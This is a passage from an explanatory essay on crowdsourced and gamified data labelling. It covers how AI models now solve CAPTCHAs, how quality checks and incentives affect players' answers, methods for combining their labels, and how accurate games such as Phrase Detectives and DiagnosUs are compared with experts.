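Machines have also caught up on many of the tests that websites use to keep them out. Software learned to read distorted text years ago, and websites switched to picture puzzles. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, a 2025 benchmark of 20 modern types, people solved 93.3 percent of the puzzles and the best AI agent solved 40.0 percent. By early 2026, leading models solved some existing types 80 to 100 percent of the time (Liu, Luo and colleagues, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, 2026). *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, by Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection, found that three leading models solved a recent picture-based version of reCAPTCHA 60,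 56 and 28 percent of the time.

Liu and colleagues then designed 27 new puzzle types, on which people scored 98.8 percent and the best model 5.9 percent. They had kept only types that a strong model failed more than 70 percent of the time, so a large gap was likely. The gap shows that people could still beat the models of early 2026 at some tasks. But solving these puzzles does not produce new labels, because a computer generates nearly all of them along with their answers.

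### What a control word still shows

In 2008, a correct answer to a control word was good evidence that a person had looked at the page. Today it shows only that the respondent, human or machine, could read that word. This is enough for an operator who only wants an accurate transcript, since a model that reads the control words correctly will probably read similar words correctly too.

The votes are a bigger problem. If three players paste in the same model's misreading of "Mooss" as "Moose", reCAPTCHA's rules would count three votes for "Moose", although all three came from one model. If neither text-recognition program had given that spelling, reCAPTCHA would then use the word as a control, with "Moose" as the correct answer, and a player who typed "Mooss", as printed, would fail.

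An operator could choose control words that current models misread, as reCAPTCHA did with the software of its day, but few such words remain in English handwriting. Only 33 words in 10,000 were misread by all three models, and about a third of those were page numbers, damaged text and similar cases, some with no clear right answer. Medieval Arabic manuscripts would supply many more, but few players of a typing game could read them.

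## Getting players to attend to the task

A player's answer to a known-answer item does not show how they reached it or, if it is wrong, what went wrong. Players can fail to do the task properly in several ways, each of which leaves different evidence. Some guess quickly to get through the items. Some care about the score and look at each item only as closely as the score requires. Others try hard but have misunderstood the task, and others give it to a chatbot.

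| Failure | Known-answer items | Same item shown twice | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing fast | Close to chance | Answers often differ | Very short |
| Playing for points | Good only if they affect the score | Answers usually agree | Short |
| Misunderstanding the task | Wrong in a consistent way | Answers agree | Normal |
| Using a chatbot | Mostly right, wrong where the chatbot is wrong | Answers mostly agree | Much the same for easy and hard items |

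Showing a player the same item twice distinguishes guessing from misunderstanding. Someone guessing between two answers repeats the first one only half the time, while someone who has misunderstood the task makes the same mistake again. Clearer instructions would help that person more than a penalty. Response times are harder to interpret, because guessers and people who know the answer are both quick. An operator can test whether players are chasing points by changing what earns points and seeing whether the answers change.

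### Points, levels and ranks

The ESP Game had five ranks, which players reached by accumulating points. After each session, they saw how many more points they needed for the next rank. By July 2008, 42 percent of the game's players had total scores within 5,000 points of a rank cutoff, although scores that close to a cutoff made up less than 2 percent of the possible range. The game's designers took this to mean that many people kept playing just to reach a new rank.

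They may be right, but the comparison with 2 percent exaggerates the effect. It assumes that scores are spread evenly over the range, but most people play a game a few times and leave, so any cutoff at a low score will have many players near it, whether or not they care about ranks. A better test would compare the number of scores just above each cutoff with the number just below it. If players stop once they have reached a rank, there should be many scores just above the cutoff and few just below. The 42 percent combines the two. Even players who want the next rank only have a reason to make more matches, which they can do by typing obvious words.

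Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017), in *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation*, measured the quantity and quality of tags separately. They randomly assigned 273 people to four versions of a task that involved tagging 15 abstract paintings with words for the emotions in them. In three versions, every tag earned 100 points. One of these also had a leaderboard with four invented rivals, and another had levels that players reached at the rivals' scores. Two raters judged how well each tag fitted its painting, from 1 (not at all) to 3.

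| Version | People | Tags per person | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No game elements | 68 | 54 | 1.44 |
| Points only | 75 | 64 | 1.39 |
| Points and leaderboard | 65 | 76 | 1.42 |
| Points and levels | 65 | 73 | 1.44 |

The leaderboard increased the number of tags by 39 percent and levels by 35 percent. The differences in quality were not statistically significant. People enjoyed the task about equally in all four versions, so the points seem to have given them a target rather than made the task more fun.

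The result is encouraging for an operator who wants more tags of the same quality. But the researchers removed nonsense tags before the rating, so the quality scores would not reflect any increase in nonsense caused by points. Every tag earned 100 points, which gave people no reason to look for better ones. People who entered more tags also tended to have lower average quality (correlation −0.38).

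Making players compete does not seem to improve their answers. *A Framework for Exploring and Evaluating Mechanics in Human Computation Games* (Siu, Zook and Riedl, 2017) reviews experiments that compared shared scores with competitive ones. In a version of the ESP Game and in a game about where to buy everyday objects, the type of scoring made no significant difference to the quality of the answers. In *Gwario*, a platform game in which players collect objects that belong to a category, pairs with a shared score were slower but more accurate than pairs who competed. The partners sat side by side and could talk, and working out answers together was the strongest predictor of accuracy. *Gwario* scored answers against known ones, so players could not gain simply by agreeing, as they could in the ESP Game.

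In a 2013 experiment, however, workers scored on agreement with their peers could do even better than workers scored against known answers. Telling workers that their answers would become the standard for judging others also improved their work significantly, even when nobody scored them. An operator can add such a message at no cost. reCAPTCHA could truthfully have shown it to every visitor, since visitors' answers did become control words.

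### A game against a plain paid task

Eickhoff, Harris and colleagues (2012), in *Quality through Flow and Immersion*, made a game of a common paid task, judging whether a web page was relevant to a search topic. In the plain version, workers read the page and gave their judgement. In the game, a word from the page slid down the screen, with the sentence it came from shown in a corner. The player steered the word into one of four buckets: the search topic, two random topics and "other". Players scored points by agreeing with one another. The words fell faster after every ten, and the game ended after five rounds. Workers earned two cents for judging one page in the plain version, and the same amount for the first ten words in the game.

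The game's final judgements agreed with professional assessors 82 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the plain version. But single answers from the game agreed with the professionals only 65 percent of the time. The game reached 82 percent by combining an average of 32 answers for each pairing of a page with a topic, so its advantage came from the number of answers, not from players answering more carefully. Each game answer also concerned a single sentence, while a plain judgement covered the whole page. The two percentages may also be based on different pages. The researchers planned at least three judgements for each of 3,200 pairings but collected only 3,000 plain judgements, enough for 1,000 pairings at that rate.

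Agreement with the professionals fell from 72 percent in the first of the game's five rounds to 67, 62, 60 and finally 54 percent, which is the clearest evidence of hasty guessing. Players may have been getting tired as well as running out of time. Eickhoff and colleagues gave answers from later rounds slightly less weight. They had also tried a version with no last round, in which players concentrated on surviving as long as possible. Fewer players came back to that version, perhaps because they could finish only by losing or giving up.

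People enjoyed the game enough to keep playing without pay. About 71 percent of games continued past the first round, the only paid one, and 80 percent of players returned for another game, compared with 23 percent of workers on the plain task. By the researchers' count, players gave 84 percent of the game's answers for free, and all 105,221 answers cost $27.74. However, paid platforms had sent all but 39 of the 795 players to the game.

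Cheating also appeared to be rarer in the game, at 2.3 percent of judgements compared with 13.5 percent in the plain version. The researchers counted people as cheats if they disagreed with the majority at least two-thirds of the time. This rule would miss a player who guesses quickly and agrees with the majority half the time.

Gamboa, Niayeshnia and colleagues point out in *Game On?* that earlier experiments often changed the task itself when they turned it into a game, and that some had mixed results. Eickhoff and colleagues' game produced cheap and useful judgements, but they changed the question, the amount of text, the time limit and the pay all at once, so their experiment cannot show how much of this result was due to people having fun.

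### Testing players who came to test themselves

*Quizz* (Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich, 2014) describes a website that offered short quizzes on subjects such as disease symptoms and film directors. The website found its players through Google advertisements and did not pay them. In September 2013, 11,825 people clicked on an advertisement and 4,091 of them answered at least one question. Some questions had known answers, which the website used to measure each player's knowledge. For questions without known answers, it used the responses of players who had done well to determine the answer.

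The website measured a player's contribution in bits. If a player chooses among *n* options and is right with probability *q*, each answer provides

log₂ *n* + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(*n* − 1))

bits of information. With four options, a player who is right 90 percent of the time provides 1.37 bits per answer. One who is right half the time provides 0.21 bits, and one who guesses provides none. A single answer from the first player is therefore worth six or seven from the second.

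Before each question, a program chose whether to test the player with a question whose answer was known or to collect an answer to an open question. An open question yields information immediately, and the program calculated its value from a cautious estimate of the player's accuracy. A test yields no new answer, but it improves that estimate and so changes the value of every open answer the player has already given. Tests are therefore most useful when a player has answered several open questions and their accuracy is still uncertain. The program also accounted for how likely the player was to leave. Players left more often after a wrong answer or when they got no feedback. Only a test allows reliable feedback straight away, so it can help keep a player as well as check their accuracy.

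Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich randomly varied what players saw. Showing the correct answer after each question raised the number of answers by 15 percent and the total information by 23 percent. Telling players only whether they had been right had no significant effect on the number of answers. Showing them how many they had got right so far produced 9 percent more answers but 2 percent less information, apparently because it also encouraged people who knew little. The reported significance levels overstate the certainty of these effects, because the statistical model assumes that the number of answers varies little between players, when many gave a few and some gave a great many.

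A leaderboard based on the percentage of correct answers reduced the number of answers by 7 percent. Leaderboards had increased participation early on, when newcomers could still reach the top. In a small follow-up, a leaderboard covering only the past week worked better than an all-time one. The leaderboard in Mekler and colleagues' experiment may have been so effective because the researchers had set the invented rivals' scores within reach.

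Players who knew little about a subject usually left after a few questions, while those who knew more stayed. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich also hired workers, some at five cents a question and others by the hour, with bonuses for good performance, but the weak ones kept answering. The best of the paid workers gave 40 answers and was right 68 percent of the time, which the researchers considered enough to settle 13 questions with 99 percent accuracy. That worker cost about 15 cents per settled question before the bonus, and the other paid workers did worse. The unpaid players cost an average of 16 cents a question in advertising at the same estimated accuracy, 12 cents at 95 percent and 9 cents at 90 percent.

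This comparison does not isolate the effect of pay, because the advertisements also targeted people interested in the subject. On the same budget, a targeted campaign produced 2,866 answers and an untargeted one produced 279, and the targeted campaign's answers each carried about a fifth more information. An operator with paid workers might gain as much by finding the right ones. The accuracy figures also assume that players make mistakes independently.

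### How many known-answer items are enough

A careless player who passes each known-answer item with probability *g* passes all *k* items with probability *g*^*k*. Someone guessing on yes/no questions (*g* = 1/2) passes five items about 3 percent of the time. With four options, a guesser passes three items only 1.6 percent of the time.

Demanding a perfect score excludes some careful players, though, because they also make mistakes. If they are right 95 percent of the time, 23 percent of them will fail at least one of five items. Operators also have to deal with players who pay attention only some of the time. A player who looks carefully at half of the yes/no questions and guesses the rest will be right 72.5 percent of the time.

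| Pass mark | Guesser passes | Half-attentive player passes | Careful player passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 2 | 25% | 53% | 90% |
| 5 out of 5 | 3.1% | 20% | 77% |
| 9 out of 10 | 1.1% | 19% | 91% |
| 18 out of 20 | 0.02% | 5.8% | 92% |

Ten known-answer items are enough to exclude nearly all guessers while keeping most careful players. Excluding players who pay attention half the time takes about twenty. These figures assume that each item is a separate chance to fail, and players can do better than guessing by following a lazy rule. Someone who always picks the longer of two texts might be right on 70 percent of the known-answer items, and would then get five out of five right 17 percent of the time.

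Tests also use up playing time. The average Quizz player gave about nine answers, so five tests would have taken more than half of them. For someone who answers 1,000 items, twenty tests are 2 percent of the work. An operator can therefore test regular players thoroughly but has to rely more on agreement between players when most people leave quickly.

The tests have to continue throughout play to catch players who start carefully and then stop trying. If one yes/no item in 20 is a test, a player who begins to guess will fail one after 40 items on average. The operator can then discard the answers that player has given since last doing well on the tests. At this rate, a player who answers 10,000 items needs 500 different tests to avoid repeats. If an expert charges $60 an hour and spends two minutes on each test, the set costs $1,000, but the operator can use it for every player as long as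 players don't share the answers.

### Checking people who compare AI outputs

Preference comparisons are harder to check, because careful people can disagree about which of two texts is better. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, look for comparisons that have a clear answer. They use a reward model, a program trained to predict which output people will prefer, and select the comparisons where its predictions are most certain. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the recorded choice in over 90 percent of the top tenth of comparisons, ranked by certainty.

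They tested these known-answer items on 90 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Each person chose the safer chatbot response in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were checks, and people who passed both earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The checks looked like any other comparison for 45 people, while for the other 45, the same two pairs included a sentence telling them which response to select.

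People who passed both ordinary-looking checks were right on 92.2 percent of the other seven comparisons, and those who failed were right on 81.1 percent. With the added instruction, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 percent. Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary-looking checks are better at identifying good annotators.

That is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. The two gaps differ by about 4 percentage points, and with seven comparisons per person, one answer changes a person's accuracy by 14 points. Even if half of each group had passed, chance would typically shift the difference by about 5 points. The added instruction could also have confused people, because one check told them to select the more harmful response after the general instructions had asked for the safer one. The experiment compares two ways of sorting annotators, all of whom could earn the same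 bonus, so it cannot show whether the bonus made people more careful.

The researchers recommend using a few tens of checks, or up to a hundred. Part of their reasoning is that annotators respond to the test itself. Suppose the bonus requires 80 percent of the checks to be right. With few checks, a careful annotator might fail through bad luck, so it makes sense to aim well above 80 percent. As the number of checks grows, luck matters less, and the annotator can safely relax towards the pass mark. The company therefore has to keep adjusting the mark or the pay. Liu and colleagues prove that, with *n* checks, its loss compared with being able to observe effort directly shrinks roughly in proportion to

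1 / √(*n* log *n*).

If this rate held exactly, going from 25 checks to 100 would reduce the loss by a factor of about 2.4.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that pay which rises steadily with measured quality works better than a single bonus. With rising pay, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of checks, so four times as many checks reduce it to a quarter. This holds when annotators can adjust their effort by small amounts. If they can choose only between a few levels, such as careful and careless, earlier research found that a single bonus is best. In a game, a rank resembles the single bonus, and a score that rises with accuracy on known-answer items resembles the rising pay. But the proofs concern money, and players may not value points in the same way.

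The same paper proposes checking annotators' answers against their own earlier answers instead of an expert's. Suppose that in each comparison, 70 percent of careful people firmly prefer one text and 30 percent the other. If the expert's preferences are divided in the same way, a careful annotator agrees with the expert 58 percent of the time and a guesser 50 percent, so it would take hundreds of comparisons to tell them apart reliably. But if the operator shows five of the comparisons again later, the careful annotator gives the same answers, while a guesser repeats all five only 3 percent of the time.

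Real people are less consistent than this. When Eickhoff and colleagues repeated items, workers gave the same judgement again 61 percent of the time in the plain task and 70 percent in the game, although the two tasks were different. Someone who always picks the first text would look perfectly consistent unless the operator swapped the order the second time, and someone who always picks the longer text would look consistent even with the order swapped.

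### When the player asks a chatbot

A labeller who pastes every comparison into a chatbot would pass most of these checks. The known-answer items are ones that a model already answers with certainty, and the chatbot will usually give the same answer to a repeated comparison. Adding more known-answer items does not help, because if the chatbot is right on 95 percent of them, its user passes just as often as the careful player in the table.

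To detect labellers who use a particular chatbot, an operator can instead check how often each labeller agrees with it on comparisons where people often disagree with it. Suppose that people working unaided agree with the chatbot on 60 percent of these comparisons, and people using it agree on 95 percent. Flagging everyone who agrees on at least 17 out of 20 would catch 98 percent of the chatbot's users and 1.6 percent of everyone else. If one labeller in ten uses the chatbot, about 13 percent of the people flagged did not use it.

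The method would probably work less well in practice. Some people prefer the long, tidy answers that a chatbot tends to pick, and would agree with it far more than 60 percent of the time. Others may use a different chatbot, or use one only for difficult items. Excluding everyone who agrees with the chatbot would also bias the remaining preferences against the kinds of answers it picks.

Time limits make copying harder. Players in Eickhoff and colleagues' game took about five seconds per answer, which leaves little time to consult a chatbot by hand. However, accuracy in that game fell as the pace increased. Time limits would also do little to hinder a program that reads the screen and answers for the player.

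Unpaid players can't earn more by using a chatbot, and Santy and colleagues argue that people who enjoy a task have less reason to use one. The experiments with games and quizzes give this some support, since many people kept answering without pay, but those experiments took place before chatbots were widely available. Games can also create other motives. A player who wants to top the leaderboard has a reason to use a chatbot, and the Digitalkoot player who typed wrong words for an hour and a half did so without pay.

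It may be safer to rely on players' curiosity than on their desire to rank highly. Someone who wants to find out how much they know learns little from a score that a chatbot earned for them. Of the changes Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich tested, showing the correct answer did the most to keep people playing. But a game can do this only for questions whose answers the operator already has, and the operator needs labels for the other questions.

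## How accurate player answers are when measured against experts

When a question has no known answer, an operator has to combine the players' answers into one label. The label's accuracy depends on both the players and the rule for combining their answers. Researchers measure this accuracy against experts' answers or laboratory tests.

### Combining several answers

The simplest rule is a majority vote. Suppose five players answer a yes/no question, each is right 70 percent of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The vote is right if at least three of them are right, which happens with probability

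10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Shared mistakes remove most of this gain. Suppose players are still right 70 percent of the time on average, but each is right 90 percent of the time on three-quarters of the items and only 10 percent of the time on the rest, which mislead nearly everyone. A vote of five is then right on 99 percent of the easy items and 1 percent of the misleading ones, or about 75 percent overall. A vote of a thousand would do hardly any better. If all players made exactly the same mistakes, a vote of any size would be no more accurate than a single player.

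### Estimating each player's errors

A majority vote gives a careless player as much weight as a careful one. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates the players' errors and the correct labels together, without any known answers.

The method starts with provisional labels, usually from a majority vote. It compares each player's answers with those labels and records how often the player gives each answer when the label is, say, "infected" or "healthy". This table of a player's habits is called a confusion matrix. The method then uses the tables to recalculate the labels. For an item, the probability that the correct label is *k* is

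*P*(*k* | answers) ∝ *P*(*k*) × ∏ *P*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ | *k*),

where *P*(*k*) is how common the label is, and *P*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ | *k*) is how often player *j* gives the answer *a*ⱼ when *k* is correct. The product runs over everyone who labelled the item. The new labels lead to new tables, which lead to new labels, and the method repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose Anna recognises 90 percent of infected blood cells and calls 5 percent of healthy cells infected. Ben and Carla each miss 60 percent of infected cells and call 10 percent of healthy ones infected. For one cell, Anna says "infected" and the other two say "healthy". A majority vote would label the cell healthy, but these three answers have a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324 if it is infected and 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.041 if it is healthy. The odds that it is infected are therefore eight to one if half of all cells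 are infected, and still two to one if only one cell in five is.

The method assumes that players make their mistakes independently once the correct label is fixed. If most players call a harmless fly a wasp, its provisional label will be "wasp". The few players who identify it correctly will then look unreliable, and the method will give their answers less weight. The method also needs enough answers from each player to fill in the table, but many players give only a few.

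Sheshadri and Lease (2013), in *SQUARE*, compared Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting on seven sets of yes/no labels from paid workers. On average, Dawid and Skene's method was right on 82.2 percent of items and majority voting on 79.2 percent. (The majority-vote figures the paper lists for the individual sets average only 76.3 percent, and Sheshadri and Lease do not explain the difference.) On two of the sets, none of the more complicated methods improved on majority voting. In one of those, the workers were so accurate that majority voting was right 94 percent of the time.

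Sheshadri and Lease also gave the method the correct answers to some items. Its average accuracy stayed at about 82 percent, whether they supplied 10 percent of the answers or 90 percent. This would make sense if most of the remaining errors were on items that many workers got wrong, because knowing more about each worker does not help with those.

### Phrase Detectives

In the game *Phrase Detectives*, players read a text and say what a highlighted phrase refers to. If a story mentions a queen and later says "she", the player can point back to the queen. Linguists call this kind of reference anaphora, and programs that analyse text need to make the same links. The player can also answer that the phrase introduces somebody new, or that it refers to nothing, like "it" in "It's five o'clock".

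According to *Aggregating Crowdsourced and Automatic Judgments to Scale Up a Corpus* (Yu, Paun and colleagues, 2022), people play the game alone and without a time limit. They start on texts that experts have labelled and move on to new texts once they are accurate enough, though the game still tests them occasionally. By October 2022, 61,391 people had registered, and a little over 4,000 had qualified to label new texts.

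At least eight players label each phrase. If they disagree, the game shows each of their answers to at least four other players, who accept or reject it. Players earn points for every answer, and more if others agree with it.

Dawid and Skene's method needs the same list of possible answers for every item, so it doesn't suit *Phrase Detectives*, where the possible answers for "she" include the earlier phrases in that particular text. Yu and colleagues therefore used a statistical model designed for linking phrases to earlier ones. The model also estimates each player's accuracy and biases.

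The third release of the labelled texts, *Phrase Detectives 3.0*, contains 805 documents with almost 1.4 million words and punctuation marks. It has 383,558 labelled phrases, about twice as many as OntoNotes, a standard expert-labelled collection of similar length. Players had finished only 580 documents, leaving mostly the long ones. Players were contributing about 1,000 judgements a day, and Yu and colleagues estimated that finishing would take 40 years by one calculation and nine by another.

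To avoid the wait, the researchers added a computer program as an extra player. They trained it on the finished documents, had it label all of them, and combined its answers with those of the human players. They then retrained the program on the combined labels and repeated the process until it stopped improving.

Adding the program changed 201 of about 6,900 labels in a set of documents that experts had also labelled. The players' original label matched the experts' in 70 of those cases, and the new label matched in 125. The program therefore corrected some mistakes that remained after players had finished answering and checking. But these cases are only 3 percent of the phrases, and they were chosen because the program and the players disagreed, so they do not show how accurate the players were overall. Yu and colleagues cite earlier analyses to support their view that the combined labels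 are extremely accurate.

Some types of phrase are harder than others for a program that learns from the players' labels. On 20 further documents labelled by experts, the best version of the program scored 56.1 out of 100 for linking phrases that refer to the same thing, and 40.1 for identifying phrases that refer to nothing. Both the program's weaknesses and mistakes in the players' labels lower these scores.

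The number of answers per phrase mattered. Finished documents averaged 20 judgements per phrase, including acceptances and rejections, and unfinished ones averaged 7.7. The program scored 52.9 at linking phrases when the researchers trained it on the players' labels for all the documents, and 54.7 when they used only the finished ones. Adding the unfinished documents helped only after the researchers had combined the players' answers with the program's.

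### Skin lesions with known diagnoses

Several of the best comparisons between players and medical experts come from DiagnosUs, a phone app where people compete to label medical images for small cash prizes. Centaur Labs runs the app and sells the labelling as a service.

*Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* (Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood, 2024) analysed a 14-day contest in which 315 people sorted images of skin lesions into seven types, including ordinary moles and melanoma. Three-quarters of the images a player saw were training images, for which the app showed the correct diagnosis after each answer. The rest came from a set of 1,511 test images, for which players got no feedback. Laboratories had confirmed every cancer in the set by examining tissue, but some diagnoses of harmless lesions came from expert consensus or follow-up visits.

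| Who decided | Test images diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|
| Average player | 42.7% |
| Eight players, simple vote | 74.9% |
| All 21 to 25 players, simple vote | 78.2% |
| Same players, weighted by accuracy in training | 79.6% |
| Seven players with the best training scores | 80.3% |
| Average dermatologist, in an earlier study | 74.7% |

The vote beat the average player by so much partly because the better players gave more answers. Of all the answers given on the test images, 58 percent were right. The dermatologists' average ranges from 70.8 to 78.6 percent within its margin of error, so the simple vote may have been no more accurate than the average dermatologist.

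If players had made independent mistakes, spread evenly over the six wrong diagnoses, two dozen votes combined would have given the right diagnosis more than 99 percent of the time. They did so only 78 percent of the time because players often made the same mistakes. On the training images, for example, players called 13.8 percent of moles melanomas but only 3.9 percent actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition. Some mistakes were probably unavoidable, because a tissue test can reveal things that an image does not show.

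Hasan and colleagues also weighted answers by each player's pattern of errors, as Dawid and Skene's method does, but measured those patterns on the training images. This raised accuracy to 79.0 percent, slightly below the result of weighting by overall accuracy. It changed 6 percent of the labels, so operators who choose different rules can get noticeably different data with almost the same accuracy.

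About 65 percent of the app's users were medical or pre-medical students and 10 percent said they had no medical experience, so they were not representative of the public. Still, the contest paid only $1,750 in prizes for 143,209 answers, or about 1.2 cents each.

### Lung scans judged by a panel

No laboratory test can settle the answer for many medical images, so researchers have to rely on expert opinion. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked DiagnosUs users whether short lung ultrasound clips showed no B-lines, separate B-lines, or B-lines that merged into a broad band. B-lines are bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs. Six experts labelled 198 test clips, and their majority answer served as the ground truth.

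In just under six days, 426 people gave 99,238 answers. The app counted an answer only if the person had been right on at least 80 percent of their last 50 clips with feedback. About a third of the answers passed this filter. They came from 114 people, 53 percent of whom had medical experience. Seven passing answers per clip were enough to get close to the best accuracy.

The players' combined labels matched the expert panel's majority answer on 87.9 percent of the test clips. Individual experts matched it on 77.2 to 90.9 percent, with an average of 85.0 percent. This comparison favours the experts, because each expert's answer helped to decide the majority. When Duggan and colleagues compared each expert with the other five, the experts' average fell to 80.8 percent, while the players' combined labels matched the same panels of five on 87.4 percent.

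The overall figure makes the players' answers look better than they were, because 70 percent of the test clips showed no B-lines. Someone who always answered "none" would have agreed with the panel on that 70 percent.

| Panel's answer | Clips | Players combined | Average expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Separate B-lines | 36 | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Merged B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |

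The players missed 18 of the 36 clips with separate lines, which accounts for most of their 24 disagreements with the panel. With so few of these clips, the gap between players and experts could be due to chance. But for a developer who wants to detect early signs of disease, the 50 percent miss rate on these clips matters more than the 87.9 percent overall agreement.

Players improved with practice, reaching an average of 80 to 81 percent after about 75 test clips. Feedback probably helped, though part of the rise may have come from weaker players leaving. The app also used labels that players agreed on as correct answers when giving feedback on other clips. As with reCAPTCHA's control words, if enough good players made the same mistake, later players could have learned the wrong answer.

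The contest prizes came to $1,100. The experts labelled 3.9 clips a minute, so one of them could have labelled all 2,384 clips in about ten hours. At $110 an hour, that would have cost the same as the prizes, so the players were cheaper than a panel of experts but not necessarily than a single expert.

Centaur Labs has an interest in such results, and its chief executive, Erik Duhaime, co-authored both DiagnosUs studies. *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-line Segmentation* (2023), a related study of how well players outline B-lines, discloses that he holds equity in the company. However, university researchers in Vienna and Queensland reached a similar conclusion on another platform. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (2020), Rinner, Kittler and colleagues showed 4,216 images to 1,245 people with different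 levels of experience and found that non-experts matched experts when they combined their answers.

### When experts disagree

An expert panel's majority answer can be wrong, which limits how precisely anyone can measure players' accuracy. If the panel is right on 90 percent of yes/no items, perfect labels would appear to be 90 percent accurate. Labels that were right 90 percent of the time would agree with the panel on only 82 percent of items if their errors were independent of the panel's. Players who had learned from the panel's answers might copy its mistakes, and could agree with it on every item while being right on 90 percent.

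Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, studied a task on which experts often disagree. They asked DiagnosUs users and dermatologists whether each of 248 magnified images of skin lesions showed features such as dots or blood vessels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

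where *p*ₒ is how often two people agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.48 means that two people agree on 74 percent of images.

| Feature | Two dermatologists | Two players | Player and dermatologists' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
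| Dots | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Globules | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Lines | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Network structures | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Regression structures | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Vessels | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

For every feature except vessels, players agreed more with the majority of five dermatologists than pairs of dermatologists agreed with each other. This comparison favors the players, because a majority of five varies less than a single person's opinion and the researchers excluded players who got fewer than 83 percent of the validation images right. The app also trained players on images on which experts had clearly agreed, so agreement on those images would partly reflect that training.

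Kentley and colleagues originally asked 20 experts to choose from 31 more detailed features. The experts agreed so little that the researchers merged these into nine broader features, then dropped three because experts still disagreed too much or there were too few examples. The study therefore can't show whether players could label the detailed features, because there are no reliable expert labels to compare players' answers with.

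### Malaria cells and a mini-game in *EVE Online*

Players have come closest to experts in games about malaria. In *Distributed Medical Image Analysis and Diagnosis through Crowd-Sourced Games* (2012), players decided whether red blood cells were infected. Each player labeled 9,394 cell images, a quarter of them control images with known answers, in less than an hour on average. The players' combined labels for the other 7,045 images matched an expert's about 98.8 percent of the time. Together, the players identified 97.8 percent of the infected cells and 99.1 percent of the healthy ones correctly.

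According to *A Review on the Applications of Crowdsourcing in Human Pathology* (2017), only 31 people took part in that research, but a later experiment with more than 2,000 players led to the same conclusion. *Applications of crowdsourcing in health*, a 2018 overview, reports 99 percent accuracy for the same project, with players finding 95.1 percent of infected cells.

These figures depend on how common infected cells are. In the smaller experiment, 22 percent of the cells were infected, and the expert agreed with 96.7 percent of the players' "infected" labels. In a blood sample with 1 percent infected cells, only 52 percent of the "infected" labels from equally skilled players would be correct. The labels would still be accurate enough to train many programs, but a patient's diagnosis would need a further check.

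Luengo-Oroz, Arranz and Frean (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Malaria Parasite Quantification*, had inexperienced volunteers count parasites in thicker blood samples, a task that can take an expert more than 20 minutes per sample. More than 6,000 people played the game, and players can achieve over 99 percent accuracy, according to the 2017 review. In a later game, described in *Collaborative intelligence and gamification for on-line malaria species differentiation*, players learned to distinguish five species of the parasite. They saw the characteristic shapes before each level and the correct solution after every answer. The researchers concluded that players' combined answers classified the species accurately.

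A biology task can also reach far more people inside a game they already play. *Deep learning is combined with massive-scale citizen science* (Sullivan, Winsnes and colleagues, 2018) describes adding one to the science-fiction game *EVE Online*. Players classified microscope images from the Human Protein Atlas, a project that maps where proteins are found in human cells. In about a year, 322,006 people took part, roughly a thousand times as many as in the DiagnosUs skin contest. The researchers then combined the players' answers with those of a machine-learning program.

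### Which tasks suit players

| Study | Possible answers | Ground truth | Combined players | Average expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria cells, 31 players | 2 | One expert | 98.8% | – |
| Lung scans, Duggan and colleagues | 3 | Majority of six experts | 87.9% | 85.0% |
| Skin lesions, Hasan and colleagues | 7 | Tissue tests for cancers, several methods for others | 78.2% | 74.7% |

Accuracy falls as the number of possible answers rises, but the studies also differ in their images, players and ground truth, so the table alone cannot show why. Comparisons within a study are more informative. Kentley and colleagues used the same 248 images and the same yes/no format for every feature, yet two players agreed far more often about blood vessels than about globules. Having only two possible answers is therefore not enough if players cannot see the difference. Features that are clear to players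 also tend to be clear to experts.

The lung study had a similar result. On clips where the players' combined label matched the panel's, an average of 89 percent of the experts agreed with one another, compared with 60 percent on clips where it did not. Players were therefore more likely to differ from the panel when the experts were divided. Those clips may be ambiguous, or they may be difficult and some experts got them wrong.

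All the medical games whose training is described gave players examples or feedback, and *Phrase Detectives* trains its players on texts with known answers. None of these studies compared trained with untrained players, so they cannot show how much the training contributed to players' accuracy. Training seems especially important for medical images, because few people would know what a B-line was without being told.

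These comparisons also do not show that playing a game makes people more accurate than working for pay. DiagnosUs offers cash prizes, and when Kentley and colleagues asked users why they took part, 70 percent said to improve their skills, 20 percent to earn money and 10 percent to compete. Eickhoff and colleagues' comparison of a game with a plain paid task cannot establish this for language tasks either.

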